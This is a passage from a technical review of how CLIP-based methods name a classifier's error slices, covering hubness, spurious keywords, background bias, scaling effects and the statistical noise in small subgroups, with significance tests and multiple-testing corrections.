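Most measurements count hubs among images, but the arithmetic is the same for texts. *NeighborRetr* (2025) counts how often each image appears among the 15 closest to a text query. *MINER* (2026) ran 8,231 queries on 3,248 images with SigLIP 2, a model similar to CLIP. If the results were spread evenly, each image would appear in about 25 of the top-ten lists. The largest hub appeared in 212. A standard correction called CSLS, which lowers the scores of points that are very similar to their nearest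 neighbours, reduced that number only to 182, although it cut the share of images that no query retrieved from 1.6% to 0.4%.

Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, offer a partial explanation. They define the conformity of an image or caption as its average cosine similarity to all others of its kind, and show that it depends almost entirely on how close its vector is to the average vector (correlation 0.9998). Common scenes lie closer to the average than unusual ones. They argue that this helps CLIP in training, because a caption of a common scene often fits several images in the batch, and being near the average reduces the penalty for those false mismatches.

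Subtracting a text's mean similarity to the correctly classified images works well against hubs. A text that is equally close to every image of the class has the same mean similarity to errors and successes, so its difference score is zero, however high that mean is. For any other text, only the difference between the two means remains. The difference score has an advantage over CSLS here, because it compares images within the class that the developer is studying.

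### Specific and general words

Subtraction removes a word's starting level, but not the differences between words in how strongly CLIP responds to them. As the Bias-to-Text example showed, a word's difference score is roughly the strength of its match multiplied by the gap between its share of the errors and its share of the successes. For example, if "land" has a strength of 2 on the published scale and fits 88% of the errors and 39% of the successes, it scores 1.0. If "bamboo" has a strength of 8 and fits 50% of the errors and 22% of the successes, it scores 2.2, even though it fits fewer of the errors than "land" does.

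CLIP responds more weakly to general words than to specific ones. Xu and colleagues tested CLIP on sorting ImageNet photographs into 34 broad categories. It was right 50.2% of the time when given the category names, and 86.4% of the time when given the names of the 608 specific classes, with each answer then matched to its category. They trace this partly to the training captions, since people seldom write "animal" under a picture of a leopard. *Using Hierarchical Controlled Vocabularies to Understand CLIP Retrieval Failures* (2026) cites a similar result for image search, where the right image came first only a fifth as often when conceptual queries replaced captions.

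Xu and colleagues' experiments also suggest a remedy, which is to score a general word by the highest score among its specific kinds. On their test with several levels of categories, this raised CLIP's mean average precision for the general categories from 24.9 to 58.7. A naming method could score "forest" this way, using "bamboo forest", "pine forest" and so on. It would have to do this separately for each image, because it can't calculate each image's highest similarity from the average image vector.

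Longer phrases can also score well because of their added detail, even when that detail is wrong. In *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026) added one plausible but wrong detail to short, correct descriptions of COCO photographs. CLIP gave the correct description the higher similarity in only 34.0% of cases, and in 27.8% when the wrong detail was a relation between objects. Guessing would give 50%. Subtraction helps if the wrong detail raises the similarity to all images equally, but not if CLIP associates the detail with forests, because the detail then raises the similarity to the errors more than to the successes.

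Kargi and colleagues retrained CLIP to tell each part of a caption from a slightly altered version, which raised the figure from 34.0% to 76.4%. However, *SPECS* reports that similar retraining, which taught a model to favour more detailed captions, made hubness worse and lowered the model's performance on retrieval and classification.

### Wording

The phrase around a word also affects its score. *Frozen Scenes, Shifting Winners* (2026) scored fixed 3D scenes with 337 caption templates. For one version of CLIP, the normalised range of a scene's scores averaged 48% across all templates and 27% when only common phrasings were counted. For 17 of the 19 scoring models tested, the template affected the scores more than any change in how the scene was rendered.

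Rankings are steadier, provided the wording changes only slightly. *PRSM* (2025) compared the first 100 images that CLIP returned for a query and for a reworded version. About 89% of the images were the same when only the opening words changed, but about 64% were the same when a language model rewrote the whole query.

If all candidates use the same template, much of its effect is part of the shared component h, which cannot change their order. The template can still affect the order, because its words can alter a candidate's meaning. When the candidates are whole captions with different structures, as in failure directions, those differences in structure can also change the order.

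In Zhang and colleagues' text-based diagnosis, better wording strengthened the correlation between performance on texts and performance on images. On FairFace, a dataset of faces labelled by age and race, the correlation was 0.18 when they wrote one plain text for each group. It rose to 0.70 when they combined the attributes into more fluent sentences, and only slightly further, to 0.72, when they used several phrasings per group.

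## Spurious words: the biases CLIP brings to the naming

The difference score does not remove CLIP associations that apply to only some of the images in a class. These can produce spurious words, which score well even though the thing they name is absent or did not cause the errors. The keyword tables published for Bias-to-Text include words that describe the images wrongly but still point to a real weakness, as well as words that describe the images correctly but are wrong about the cause.

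### Ants described as bees

Kim and colleagues applied Bias-to-Text to ImageNet's training images, with CLIP as a zero-shot classifier. CLIP recognised 30.0% of the ants. The table lists some of the keywords for the ants CLIP got wrong, with its accuracy on ants whose captions contain each word. The last column, calculated from those accuracies, is the word's frequency in captions of errors divided by its frequency in captions of successes. For "bee", it is 87.1/12.9 divided by 70/30, or 2.9.

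| Keyword | Score | Accuracy | Frequency in errors ÷ frequency in successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| flower | 1.03 | 20.9% | 1.6 |
| bee | 0.99 | 12.9% | 2.9 |
| spider | 0.78 | 29.5% | 1.0 |
| fly | 0.75 | 24.2% | 1.3 |
| beetle | 0.58 | 30.4% | 1.0 |

Kim and colleagues present "flower" as a discovery, because the classifier tends to mistake ants on flowers for bees. The word probably describes the pictures, and the flowers are a plausible cause of the error, which one could test by removing them. The word "bee" only repeats the classifier's wrong answer. Some of the pictures may show a bee next to the ant, or a bee mislabeled as an ant. In the others, the captioner, ClipCap, made the same mistake as the classifier, which is likely because it writes its captions from CLIP's vectors.

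"Spider" and "beetle" are as common in the captions of correctly classified ant pictures as in those of misclassified ones, so ClipCap apparently uses these words whether or not the classifier recognises the ant. Yet both words have clearly positive scores, probably because the classifier is itself a version of CLIP. It misclassifies an ant when the picture is closer to another class name than to "ant", and ImageNet has classes for several spiders and beetles. The misclassified pictures will therefore tend to be closer to those names, regardless of their content.

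The same circularity appears in other classes. Among pictures of stethoscopes, the word "stethoscope" scored −3.04, because a zero-shot classifier succeeds on the pictures closest to the class name. The highest score in the tables, 7.01, is for "swings" among pictures of horizontal bars, which the classifier often classified as swings. Some of the playgrounds pictured may contain real swings, but the score can't show whether they do.

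Kim and colleagues also use such keywords to look for wrong labels. In one example, the label is "fly", the classifier predicts "bee", and the caption mentions a bee on a yellow flower. They conclude that the label is wrong. They may be right, but the classifier and the captioner both use CLIP, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models. El Kayouhi and colleagues also rejected this use of the keywords.

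### Snow described as rain

For ImageNet-C, Kim and colleagues mixed 5,000 pictures containing artificial snow with 5,000 ordinary ones. The classifier was a standard network trained on ImageNet, so the circularity above does not arise. "Snow falling" scored 3.05 and "rain falling" 2.58. The classifier was right on 27.9% of the pictures with "snow falling" in their captions and 0.9% of those with "rain falling", compared with 64.6% overall.

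The added streaks are snow, so "rain falling" is a wrong description. The weakness behind it is real and unlikely to be due to chance in a few pictures, since a rate that rounds to 0.9% requires at least 106 pictures. ClipCap's captions may mention only falling rain when the snow is heavy enough to hide the object.

Measuring accuracy on pictures that match a phrase can expose a bad name, but "rain falling" would easily pass that check. A developer who trusted the name might collect photographs of rain, which might do little to improve accuracy on snow. Looking at a few of the pictures would be enough to correct the name.

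On pictures with artificial frost, "snow" had a score of 0.70, but the classifier was right on 70.8% of the pictures whose captions included the word, slightly above its overall accuracy of 67.7%. Perhaps CLIP matches frost to "snow", while ClipCap uses the word mainly in captions for pictures of real snow.

### Context inside the text vectors

CLIP's training captions leave out much of what the pictures show. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *SAGE* how this creates a bias. If photographs of landbirds usually show land, training can pull the vector for "a photo of a landbird" towards land backgrounds as well as the bird.

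Dai and Joshi (2024), in *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations*, tested whether CLIP associates animals with their usual backgrounds. They used 800 to 1,000 images per category, none of which contained the thing named in the text. "A photo of a camel" was more similar to images of deserts than to images of pastures, and the reverse was true of "a photo of a cow". "A photo of desert" was also more similar to images of camels than to images of cows. "A photo of a dog" showed no comparable difference between forests and deserts.

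If a classifier failed on cars in the desert, "camel" might therefore score well as a name for the errors, and if it failed on camels, "desert" might score well even for pictures taken in a stable. The difference score would not remove either association.

CLIP also shares the background bias that researchers use it to name in classifiers. Ye and colleagues measured a zero-shot worst-group accuracy of 27.5% on Waterbirds for a small CLIP model, well below the roughly 60% accuracy of the trained classifiers whose errors the naming methods explain. Kim and colleagues reported a higher figure with another CLIP model and different prompts. When Dai and Joshi erased the backgrounds, CLIP's accuracy rose on landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, but fell on waterbirds on water. This sensitivity to backgrounds helps "forest" get a high score, but it could also raise the score of "woodpecker".

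### CounterAnimal and the dispute over backgrounds

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built a dataset called CounterAnimal to measure how much CLIP relies on backgrounds in ordinary photographs (*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*). They took animal names from ImageNet, collected 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal from the nature site iNaturalist, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then classified the photographs with a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32, trained on the public dataset LAION-400M.

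The researchers kept an animal if accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. They put photographs with the background where the model did best into an easy set, and those with the background where it did worst into a hard set. The two sets cover 45 animal classes, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

The model's accuracy fell from 67.1% on the easy set to 37.0% on the hard set. This exaggerates the effect, because the researchers used the same model's results to choose the backgrounds. Results from other models give a fairer estimate. OpenAI's CLIP model of the same size fell from 69.1% to 45.6%, and its larger ViT-L/14 from 85.4% to 70.3%. Classifiers trained only on ImageNet lost less, which suggests that part of the drop is specific to CLIP models.

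Other features of an image can change along with its background. The model that Wang and colleagues used for selection recognised 79.7% of flamingos in water and 55.5% of those against the sky. A flamingo against the sky is usually flying, while one in water is usually standing. With equal numbers of each, "sky" would fit 69% of the errors and 41% of the successes. The word would describe the errors and separate them from the successes, but the pose could be causing the errors. In that case, pasting standing flamingos onto a sky would not reproduce them.

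Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi make this objection in *Concept Regions Matter*, with flamingos as one example. They divide each image into seven regions with similar CLIP vectors, block CLIP's attention to one region at a time, and measure how far the image's similarity to the predicted class falls. If the regions that matter most lie mainly in the background, they count the error as background-driven. For the other errors, they ask GPT-4o whether the predicted and true classes look alike and, if so, count the error as a fine-grained confusion, such as a jaguar mistaken for a cheetah.

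Their CLIP model, ViT-B/16, misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. They attribute only 6.23% of cases in the easy set and 7.26% in the hard set to the background, and 60.4% across the dataset to fine-grained confusion. These must be shares of the errors, since 60.4% is more than the total error rate. Errors caused by the background would then affect 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones, a difference that explains only 1.4 of the 14.5 percentage points between the two error rates.

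This method identifies the part of the image that supplies most of the evidence for the wrong answer, but that part may not be what decided the answer. Suppose a jaguar's body adds 0.080 to the similarity with "jaguar" and 0.076 to the similarity with "cheetah", while the grass behind it adds 0.004 and 0.010. "Cheetah" wins by 0.086 to 0.084. The body supplies 88% of the evidence for "cheetah", so the method would classify this as a fine-grained confusion, even though the classifier would have been right without the grass.

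Another experiment in the same paper suggests that such cases are common. Agarwal and colleagues took 50 images from each of 33 classes and used an image editor to place every object in 20 different backgrounds. Accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 percentage points, with little or no decline for some classes and more than 50 points for others. Accuracy on the edited images was 52.2%, and 15.6% of the errors were background-driven, or about 7.5% of all the edited images. This is less than a third of the lost accuracy, although the researchers meant to change only the background. Flaws in the editing may explain part of the difference, but 41 people rated how well it preserved the objects at an average of 4.86 out of 5.

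The supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* also lists CLIP's most frequent answers for each background. For railway tracks, they include "bullet train" and "freight car". Neither is among the 33 classes, so both answers were always wrong.

The dispute is about CLIP as a classifier, but it also matters whenever a naming method proposes a background as the cause of errors. The background word may fit only because of the animal's pose, as with the flamingos, and a heat map centred on the animal does not rule out the background as a cause. Pasting the same animal onto another background, as with the Waterbirds cut-outs, would be a more direct test.

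### Position, colour and binding

CLIP can also give the right word too low a score because of where the object is. In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed 17 CLIP-type models photographs of an object on, beside or under a piece of furniture. The models had to choose between the object, the furniture, both and a false answer. OpenAI's small model correctly chose "both" for 62.9% of the photographs with the object on the furniture, near the centre, but for only 31.9% of the others. All 17 models scored lower on the others, by 17.5 to 56 percentage points.

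The objects in those photographs also vary in size and context. When Chew and colleagues pasted small pictures of a fixed size onto a textured canvas, four models averaged 25.5% accuracy with the picture in the centre and 22.1% with it near the edge, so position alone has a much smaller effect than the first test suggests. In the models they examined more closely, the vectors for parts of the image still held information about the object at the edge, but the final image vector drew mainly on the centre.

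An object's size matters more. When Agarwal and colleagues shrank the objects in their edited images, accuracy fell from 52.2% to 25.0%, and the share of background-driven errors rose from 15.6% to 33.9%. When a small object causes a classifier's errors, the name of the surrounding scene may therefore outscore the object's name.

The evidence on colour is less direct because it comes only from images of text. In *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026) varied only the colour of the letters in images of single words. They compared CLIP's vectors for these images with directions defined by opposites, such as positive and negative. Several words moved towards the positive end when green and the negative end when blue. If photographs behave in the same way, a difference in colour between errors and successes could raise the score of an abstract word such as "pleasant".

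Chew and colleagues also review earlier findings that CLIP often behaves like a "bag of words", meaning it struggles to connect attributes with the right objects. A photo of a black dog beside a white fence may match "a white dog" quite well. This is a particular problem for captions that combine several details, such as those in failure directions. Kargi and colleagues' finding that CLIP was worst at rejecting captions with a wrong relation between objects fits this pattern. NegCLIP, one of the models Chew and colleagues compared, had extra training meant to improve such distinctions, but it still had a gap of 27.8 points between central and off-centre objects.

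### Whether larger models help

Wang and colleagues report that larger CLIP models are more robust, because their accuracy falls less from the easy photographs to the hard ones. The table shows this for five models, trained on the same data and listed in order of size. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, is the error rate on the hard set divided by the error rate on the easy set.

| Model | Easy | Hard | Drop in points | Hard error rate ÷ easy error rate |
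|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 1.75 |
| ViT-L/14 | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 1.90 |
| ViT-H/14 | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 | 1.88 |
| ViT-G/14 | 86.8% | 73.3% | 13.5 | 2.02 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.85 |

The drop shrinks because larger models make fewer errors on both sets. An unusual background nearly doubles the error rate even for the largest model. Better-filtered training data also reduces the drop, but not the ratio of the two error rates, which is 1.88 for a ViT-L/14 trained on the filtered DataComp collection.

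Other tests also give little reason to expect larger models to be less biased. On Waterbirds, Ye and colleagues measured almost the same worst-group accuracy for ViT-L/14 (27.6%) as for the much smaller ViT-B/32 (27.5%). In Chew and colleagues' photographs, the larger of OpenAI's two models had the smaller centre bias, but in the EVA-02 family the bias grew with model size, from 42.5 to 53.5 points.

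Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, compared 194 public models. The rank correlation between parameter count and ImageNet accuracy was 0.68. For worst-group accuracy, the correlation was 0.48 on CelebA and 0.05 on UrbanCars, where both the background and a second object can suggest the wrong type of car. In 26 comparisons between models that differed only in size, the larger model scored on average 2.6 points higher on ImageNet but 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars.

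Training data was a better predictor of worst-group accuracy. Models trained on one filtered collection of about 2 billion image-text pairs averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. The two groups of models also differed in other ways, so the filtering may not explain the whole gap.

A developer can score the candidates with a second CLIP model and discard words that do well with only one. A word that does well with both may still be spurious, because CLIP models can share biases. Wang and colleagues found that backgrounds chosen because one CLIP model failed on them also lowered the accuracy of every other CLIP model they tested.

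### Attributes without the class name

Many candidate words are attributes, such as "red" or "striped". Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, tested how much such words contribute to CLIP's answers. In a common method, the language model GPT-3 describes each class, and CLIP compares the image with phrases that combine the class name and a description. They removed the class names from these phrases, leaving only the descriptions.

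| Texts for each class | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Class name only | 55.3% |
| Class name with GPT-3's descriptions | 59.5% |
| GPT-3's descriptions only | 15.5% |
| Five of GPT-3's descriptions, chosen using images | 19.4% |
| Five attributes from a larger list, chosen using images | 23.8% |
| All attributes from the larger list, weighted using images | 45.5% |

The researchers blame the fall to 15.5% on GPT-3 having written its descriptions without seeing any images. For example, it describes strawberries as red, but those in a test set of sketches have no colour. They conclude that the way of choosing attributes matters and the vocabulary does not, but in their own results the vocabulary mattered at least as much. Choosing with images added 3.9 points, and the larger list added another 4.4. Without the limit of five, weighting with images reached only 18.1% for GPT-3's descriptions,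 compared with 45.5% for the larger list.

The fall in accuracy to 15.5% shows that the success of a whole phrase is weak evidence about the words added to the class name. Gare and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which random words did as well as the descriptions, as long as the class name stayed in the phrase. CLIP may still recognise attributes more often than 15.5% of the time, because many classes share the same attributes and even a perfect reading of a few could not tell them all apart. Guessing among 1,000 classes would give an accuracy of 0.1%.

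The same caution applies to a candidate such as "a photo of a bird in a forest", since most of its similarity to an image may come from "bird". A difference score cancels that part only if the errors match "bird" as well as the successes do, and the strongly negative score for "stethoscope" shows that this is not always so. Scoring "forest" alone avoids the problem. With attributes, however, the scores of related words tend to rise together. Gare and colleagues note that objects with a high score for "ripe" also have one for "red", so "ripe" could seem to explain errors that share only a colour. One possible control is to put random words into the same phrase and keep a candidate only if it clearly outscores them.

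## Small subgroups: how noise becomes an explanation

A word can also score well by chance rather than because of CLIP's biases. In the first version of their paper, Kim and colleagues list "cat" as a keyword for ImageNet's toilet tissue class, with a score of 0.97 and an accuracy of 0.0%. They say the classifier mistakes toilet tissue for paper towels when a cat appears because cats are more common in kitchens than in bathrooms.

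But the ImageNet validation set they used has only 50 pictures per class, so probably only a few showed a cat. They also picked the classes on which the classifier did worst. If a classifier gets 30% of a class right, it will get three randomly chosen pictures all wrong about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34). The kitchen explanation may be right, but a few pictures aren't enough to tell it apart from bad luck. The second version adds that another type of network, ViT, "corrects" the cat bias. One or two changed answers might be enough to produce that result. The final version uses ImageNet's training images instead, about 1,280 per class, and its ImageNet keyword tables cover other classes.

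### How large the subgroups were

Bias-to-Text lists an accuracy beside each keyword, measured on the images whose captions contain that keyword. Kim and colleagues don't publish how many images each keyword covers. Several keywords have an accuracy of 0.0%, including "area" and "great bird" for waterbirds, five of the ten keywords for Dollar Street's wardrobes ("cave", "man", "sleeps", "living" and "shed") and seven of the ten for stoves.

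The percentages do give a minimum size for most subgroups. An accuracy of 61.5% for "forest" requires at least 13 images, because 8 correct out of 13 is the smallest combination that rounds to that percentage. An accuracy of 0.0% can come from a single image.

The final appendix gives two accuracies for waterbirds, 86.66% in the text and 75.6% in the keyword table. Only the second is possible with the 266 waterbirds in the validation set, because no whole number of correct answers gives 86.66%. Getting 201 right gives 75.56%, the figure in the earlier version, so the classifier got 65 waterbirds wrong.

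A small subgroup gives only a rough estimate of how the classifier would do on many more pictures of the same kind. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines error slices by expected loss, which is a long-run measure of this kind. An exact 95% interval shows which long-run accuracies are compatible with the observed count. If the classifier gets none of n images right, the upper end of the interval is the accuracy p at which this would happen 2.5% of the time:

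(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

For two images, p = 1 − 0.158 = 0.842, so a result of 0 out of 2 is compatible with a true accuracy of up to about 84%. That is higher than the 75.6% for waterbirds as a whole. The table gives the intervals for several keywords, assuming the smallest subgroup that fits the published accuracy.

| Keyword | Class | Published accuracy | Smallest subgroup | Exact 95% interval |
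|---|---|---|---|---|
| area | Waterbird | 0.0% | 0 of 1 | 0–98% |
| bird of prey | Waterbird | 66.7% | 2 of 3 | 9–99% |
| woods | Waterbird | 62.5% | 5 of 8 | 24–91% |
| forest | Waterbird | 61.5% | 8 of 13 | 32–86% |
| tree | Waterbird | 41.7% | 5 of 12 | 15–72% |
| branch | Waterbird | 35.7% | 5 of 14 | 13–65% |
| player | Blond hair | 27.8% | 5 of 18 | 10–53% |

The real subgroups may be larger, which would make the intervals narrower. At the sizes assumed here, even the accuracy for "forest" is compatible with no weakness, although other evidence shows that the weakness is real. Chance is an unlikely explanation for "player", because the classifier gets 86.0% of blond celebrities right and the top of the interval for "player" is far below that.

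### The noise in a difference score

The difference score doesn't depend on these small subgroups, because it compares each keyword with every image in the class. "Area" scored −0.09 and "great bird" −0.80, so a developer who ranked keywords by score would have ignored both. But the score is also noisy, and the amount of noise depends on how many images the classifier got wrong and how many it got right.

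Suppose the similarities to a word have standard deviation σ in both sets, and the images are independent. The average of n similarities then has variance σ²/n. The score is the difference between two such averages, so their variances add, and its standard error is

SE = σ · √(1/n_wrong + 1/n_correct)

The smaller set contributes most of the noise. With 65 misclassified and 201 correctly classified waterbirds, the square root of 1/65 + 1/201 is 0.143. Doubling the misclassified set would lower it to 0.113, while doubling the correctly classified set would lower it only to 0.134.

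Kim and colleagues don't publish σ, but one can estimate it from a keyword's score and AUROC, using the normal model from the Bias-to-Text section. For "bamboo", the score was 2.85 and the AUROC 0.29. A standard normal variable falls below −0.553 with probability 0.29, so

σ = 2.85 / (0.553 × √2) = 3.64

This gives a standard error of 3.64 × 0.143 = 0.52. If a method scores 20 words unrelated to the errors, their true scores are all zero. The largest of 20 independent normal values lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring word would score about 0.97, close to Kim and colleagues' cut-off of 1.0. The chance that at least one word exceeds 1.0 is 42%.

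This is an illustration, and its σ is probably too high, because "bamboo" fits the errors unevenly. The same calculation gives a σ of about 2.4 for "forest" and 2.5 for "woods". With σ = 2.5, the standard error is 0.36, the best of 20 unrelated words scores 0.67 on average, and the chance that any of them exceeds 1.0 is 5%. About 6 of the 20 words would exceed the earlier version's cut-off of 0.2, so that cut-off would give much less protection.

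The result also depends on the length of the list. Domino used 10,000 words. If their scores were independent, the highest would lie on average 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, which is a score of 1.4 with σ = 2.5. But scores for related words like "forest" and "woods" rise and fall together, so a real list behaves like a shorter list of independent words.

Small classes have much noisier scores. The published accuracy for wardrobes is 60.7%, which requires at least 28 images, 17 classified correctly and 11 incorrectly. At that size and with σ = 2.5, the standard error is 0.97, and the best of ten unrelated words would score 1.5 on average. The highest-scoring wardrobe keyword, "cave", scored 1.83, which at least one of ten unrelated words would reach about a quarter of the time. The class may have been larger, though. The first version of the paper also reverses two accuracies from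 the final tables, giving 60.7% for stoves and 50.0% for wardrobes.

### Choosing and testing on the same images

These intervals and standard errors assume that someone chose the word before looking at the images. Bias-to-Text takes its keywords from the captions of misclassified images and then measures accuracy on a set that includes those images. If a word appears in only one caption in the class, it can enter the list only if the classifier got that image wrong, so its listed accuracy has to be 0%.

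The table shows how much this matters for a word that is unrelated to the errors and appears in the captions of n of the 266 waterbirds.

| Images with the word | Upper end of the interval if all are wrong | Chance that all are wrong, word chosen in advance | Chance that all are wrong, given at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 24% | 100% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 5.9% | 14% |
| 3 | 70.8% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
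| 4 | 60.2% | 0.33% | 0.49% |
| 5 | 52.2% | 0.08% | 0.10% |

The last column applies to any word that can come from the errors' captions. Dozens of captions with several words each give many chances for a word to appear in one or two captions and have an accuracy of 0%. An accuracy of 0% across four or five images is much harder to explain by chance.

Ranking adds a second bias. The word at the top of the list ranks first partly because its true score is high and partly because noise raised its measured score, so its score will usually fall on new images. In the example with 20 unrelated words, the top word's score would fall from 0.97 to about zero.

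The grouping step can cause the same problem, as in the earlier example of zebras with people. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats slice discovery only as a way to generate hypotheses. To test them, its tool, SemSlicer, looks for every example that fits a stated criterion.

### False members of a rare group

To test a word on a complete slice, a developer has to know which images belong to the slice. If CLIP selects them and wrongly matches a few images in every hundred, the false matches can outnumber the true members of a rare group.

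Suppose a class has 1,000 images, and 20 of them show a certain feature. The classifier gets only 4 of these 20 right, but 882 of the other 980. CLIP finds 18 of the 20, including the 4 that the classifier got right, and wrongly matches 5% of the other 980.

| Images | Number | Classified correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True members found by CLIP | 18 | 4 | 22% |
| False matches | 49 | 44 | 90% |
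| All matches | 67 | 48 | 72% |
| Whole class | 1,000 | 886 | 89% |

Accuracy on the true members is 66 points below accuracy on the class, but accuracy on the matched group is only 17 points below. If the developer applied the 20-point standard that Johnson and colleagues used, they would reject a correct name for a severe weakness.

Only 27% of the matched images belong to the subgroup, even though CLIP made the right decision for about 95% of all images. This precision is close to the 0.25 that Kim and colleagues found with the plain names "land" and "water". If half the class had the feature, the same error rates would give a precision of 95% and a measured accuracy of 24%, compared with a true accuracy of 20%.

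False matches can also make a harmless feature look like a weakness. Suppose the classifier gets 16 of the 18 true members right but only 24 of CLIP's 49 false matches, most of which are blurred pictures. The matched group then has an accuracy of 60%, compared with 88% for the class. The name passes the 20-point test, although the classifier is no less accurate on images that truly have the named feature. Collecting more images would not help, because CLIP would match more blurred pictures too.

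A developer who knows the precision can correct the measured accuracy by subtracting the contribution of the false matches. But the correction divides by the precision, so a precision of 27% multiplies the sampling error by almost four. Checking the 67 matched pictures and removing the false ones takes a few minutes and gives a better estimate. It doesn't recover the pictures that CLIP missed, which can be a large share of the subgroup when the feature is very rare.

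### Minimum sizes and fresh images

The simplest protection is to ignore small groups. Johnson and colleagues dropped any description for which they found fewer than 15 matching images, which left 43 descriptions based on Domino's groups and 51 based on random samples of errors. PRIME, a method described in the next section, also uses thresholds on group size.

A minimum of 15 images removes most false alarms but not all. Suppose the classifier is right on 80% of a class and does equally well on the images that fit a description. Its measured accuracy on 15 of those images will be 60% or lower about 6% of the time, which would count as a 20-point gap. With 5 images this would happen 26% of the time, and with 50 images about 0.1% of the time.

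A minimum subgroup size also hides rare weaknesses. An unbalanced Waterbirds validation set would contain only about 13 waterbirds pictured in forests, so a minimum of 15 would exclude the error that the dataset was built to contain. A developer who suspects a rare weakness has to collect more pictures of it.

Testing a word on images that weren't used to choose it removes the selection effects. A developer can get such images by splitting the validation set, choosing words on one half and scoring them on the other. With the waterbirds, that leaves about 33 errors in the test half, and the standard error (with σ = 2.5) rises from 0.36 to 0.50. However, the developer can then test just the one or two best words instead of 20, which partly makes up for the lost precision.

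Reproducing a result on the same images is not a fresh test, because anyone who runs the same classifier and captioner on the same 266 waterbirds should again find an accuracy of 0% for "area". El Kayouhi and colleagues also tried Bias-to-Text on a new dataset, which better tests whether the method works elsewhere but can't confirm individual waterbird keywords.

### Significance tests

*FreaAI* (2021), which searches for weak slices defined by combinations of one to three data features, tests each slice with the hypergeometric distribution. If K of N records are classified correctly overall, and k of the n records in a slice, the p-value is the chance that n randomly drawn records would include k or fewer correct ones:

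p = Σ P(X = x | N, n, K), summed over x from 0 to k

The third column of the earlier table gives these p-values for the waterbirds. FreaAI also reports results with a stricter threshold of 0.01. A keyword with no correct answers would need at least four images to meet it.

A difference score has no equally simple formula, but a permutation test serves the same purpose without assuming normal distributions. The developer randomly reassigns the labels "right" and "wrong" among the images of the class, keeping 65 wrong and 201 right, then recalculates every word's score and records only the highest. If the highest score is 2.12 or more in only three of 1,000 shuffles, a word that scored 2.12 with the original labels has a p-value of about 0.003. Because the test compares the highest original score with the highest score from each shuffle, it accounts for the length of the list and for words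 whose scores rise and fall together.

Bias-to-Text takes its candidate keywords from the errors' captions, so the keyword extraction also has to be repeated for each shuffle. This requires captions for the correctly classified images too. Kim and colleagues extracted the keywords for CelebA in 5 seconds, so a thousand extractions would take about an hour and a half, plus scoring time.

A low p-value shows only that a word's similarity is related to the errors. A spurious word such as "zoo" in the earlier forest example can therefore pass a permutation test, and more images will make its p-value lower.

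*GH-ESD* (2025) rejects fixed error thresholds partly because a high error rate in a subgroup can come from noisy grouping or false matches. Instead, it tests whether errors become more common as images match a hypothesis more strongly. It keeps a hypothesis only if the rank correlation between match score and error is at least 0.5 and the p-value is below 0.05. The test uses the whole range of match scores, so it needs no cutoff for group membership.

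The requirement of 0.5 is strict when the outcome for each image is either right or wrong. For a word with the AUROC of "forest", and with 24% of the class misclassified, the correlation across single images would be about 0.37. *GH-ESD* uses what it calls a multi-scale version of the test, and correlations between averages over groups of images would normally be higher. The requirement is even harder to meet for rare features. In the example with 1,000 images, even if CLIP ranked the 20 true members above all the others, the correlation would be only about 0.07, because 98 of the 114 errors are on images without the feature.

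### Correcting for many words

On average, one in 20 unrelated words will reach a p-value of 0.05, so that value means little for the best of 20 words. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) describes the same problem in tabular data, where most slices of a small sample contain few examples and many large effects appear by chance. It compares three corrections on US census data.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 words each needs a p-value of at most 0.0025. It limits the chance of any false name to 5%, but it misses more real ones. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the words by p-value, from smallest to largest, and finds the last one whose p-value is at most its rank times 0.0025. It accepts that word and every word before it, and under standard assumptions it keeps the expected share of false names among those accepted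 to 5%. The third method, α-investing, starts with an allowance of acceptable error, uses part of it on each test and regains some with each discovery. It works best when the most promising slices come first, but the developer must set the order without looking at the results.

Applied to the scores in the waterbird keyword table, the two values of σ from above give these one-sided p-values:

| Keyword | Score | p-value if σ = 2.5 | p-value if σ = 3.64 |
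|---|---|---|---|
| forest | 2.12 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| woods | 1.94 | below 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| tree | 1.45 | below 0.0001 | 0.0026 |
| branch | 1.20 | 0.0004 | 0.010 |
| prey | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

With σ = 2.5, the first four words pass both corrections. With σ = 3.64, "forest" and "woods" pass Bonferroni, and "tree" narrowly fails. "Tree" also passes Benjamini-Hochberg, but "branch" narrowly fails. These p-values don't account for how the keywords were chosen, but "forest" and "woods" score so far above the noise that chance is a poor explanation for either. The next word on the list, "prey", can't be distinguished from an unrelated word.

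The number of keywords can overstate the number of separate tests. In CelebA's "not blond" class, nine keywords, including "feet size", "weight" and "favorite outfit", have the same accuracy, 94.8%. They probably come from one stock caption that ClipCap wrote for many faces. A Bonferroni correction would count them as nine tests, while a permutation test would in effect count them as little more than one.

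### Pooling

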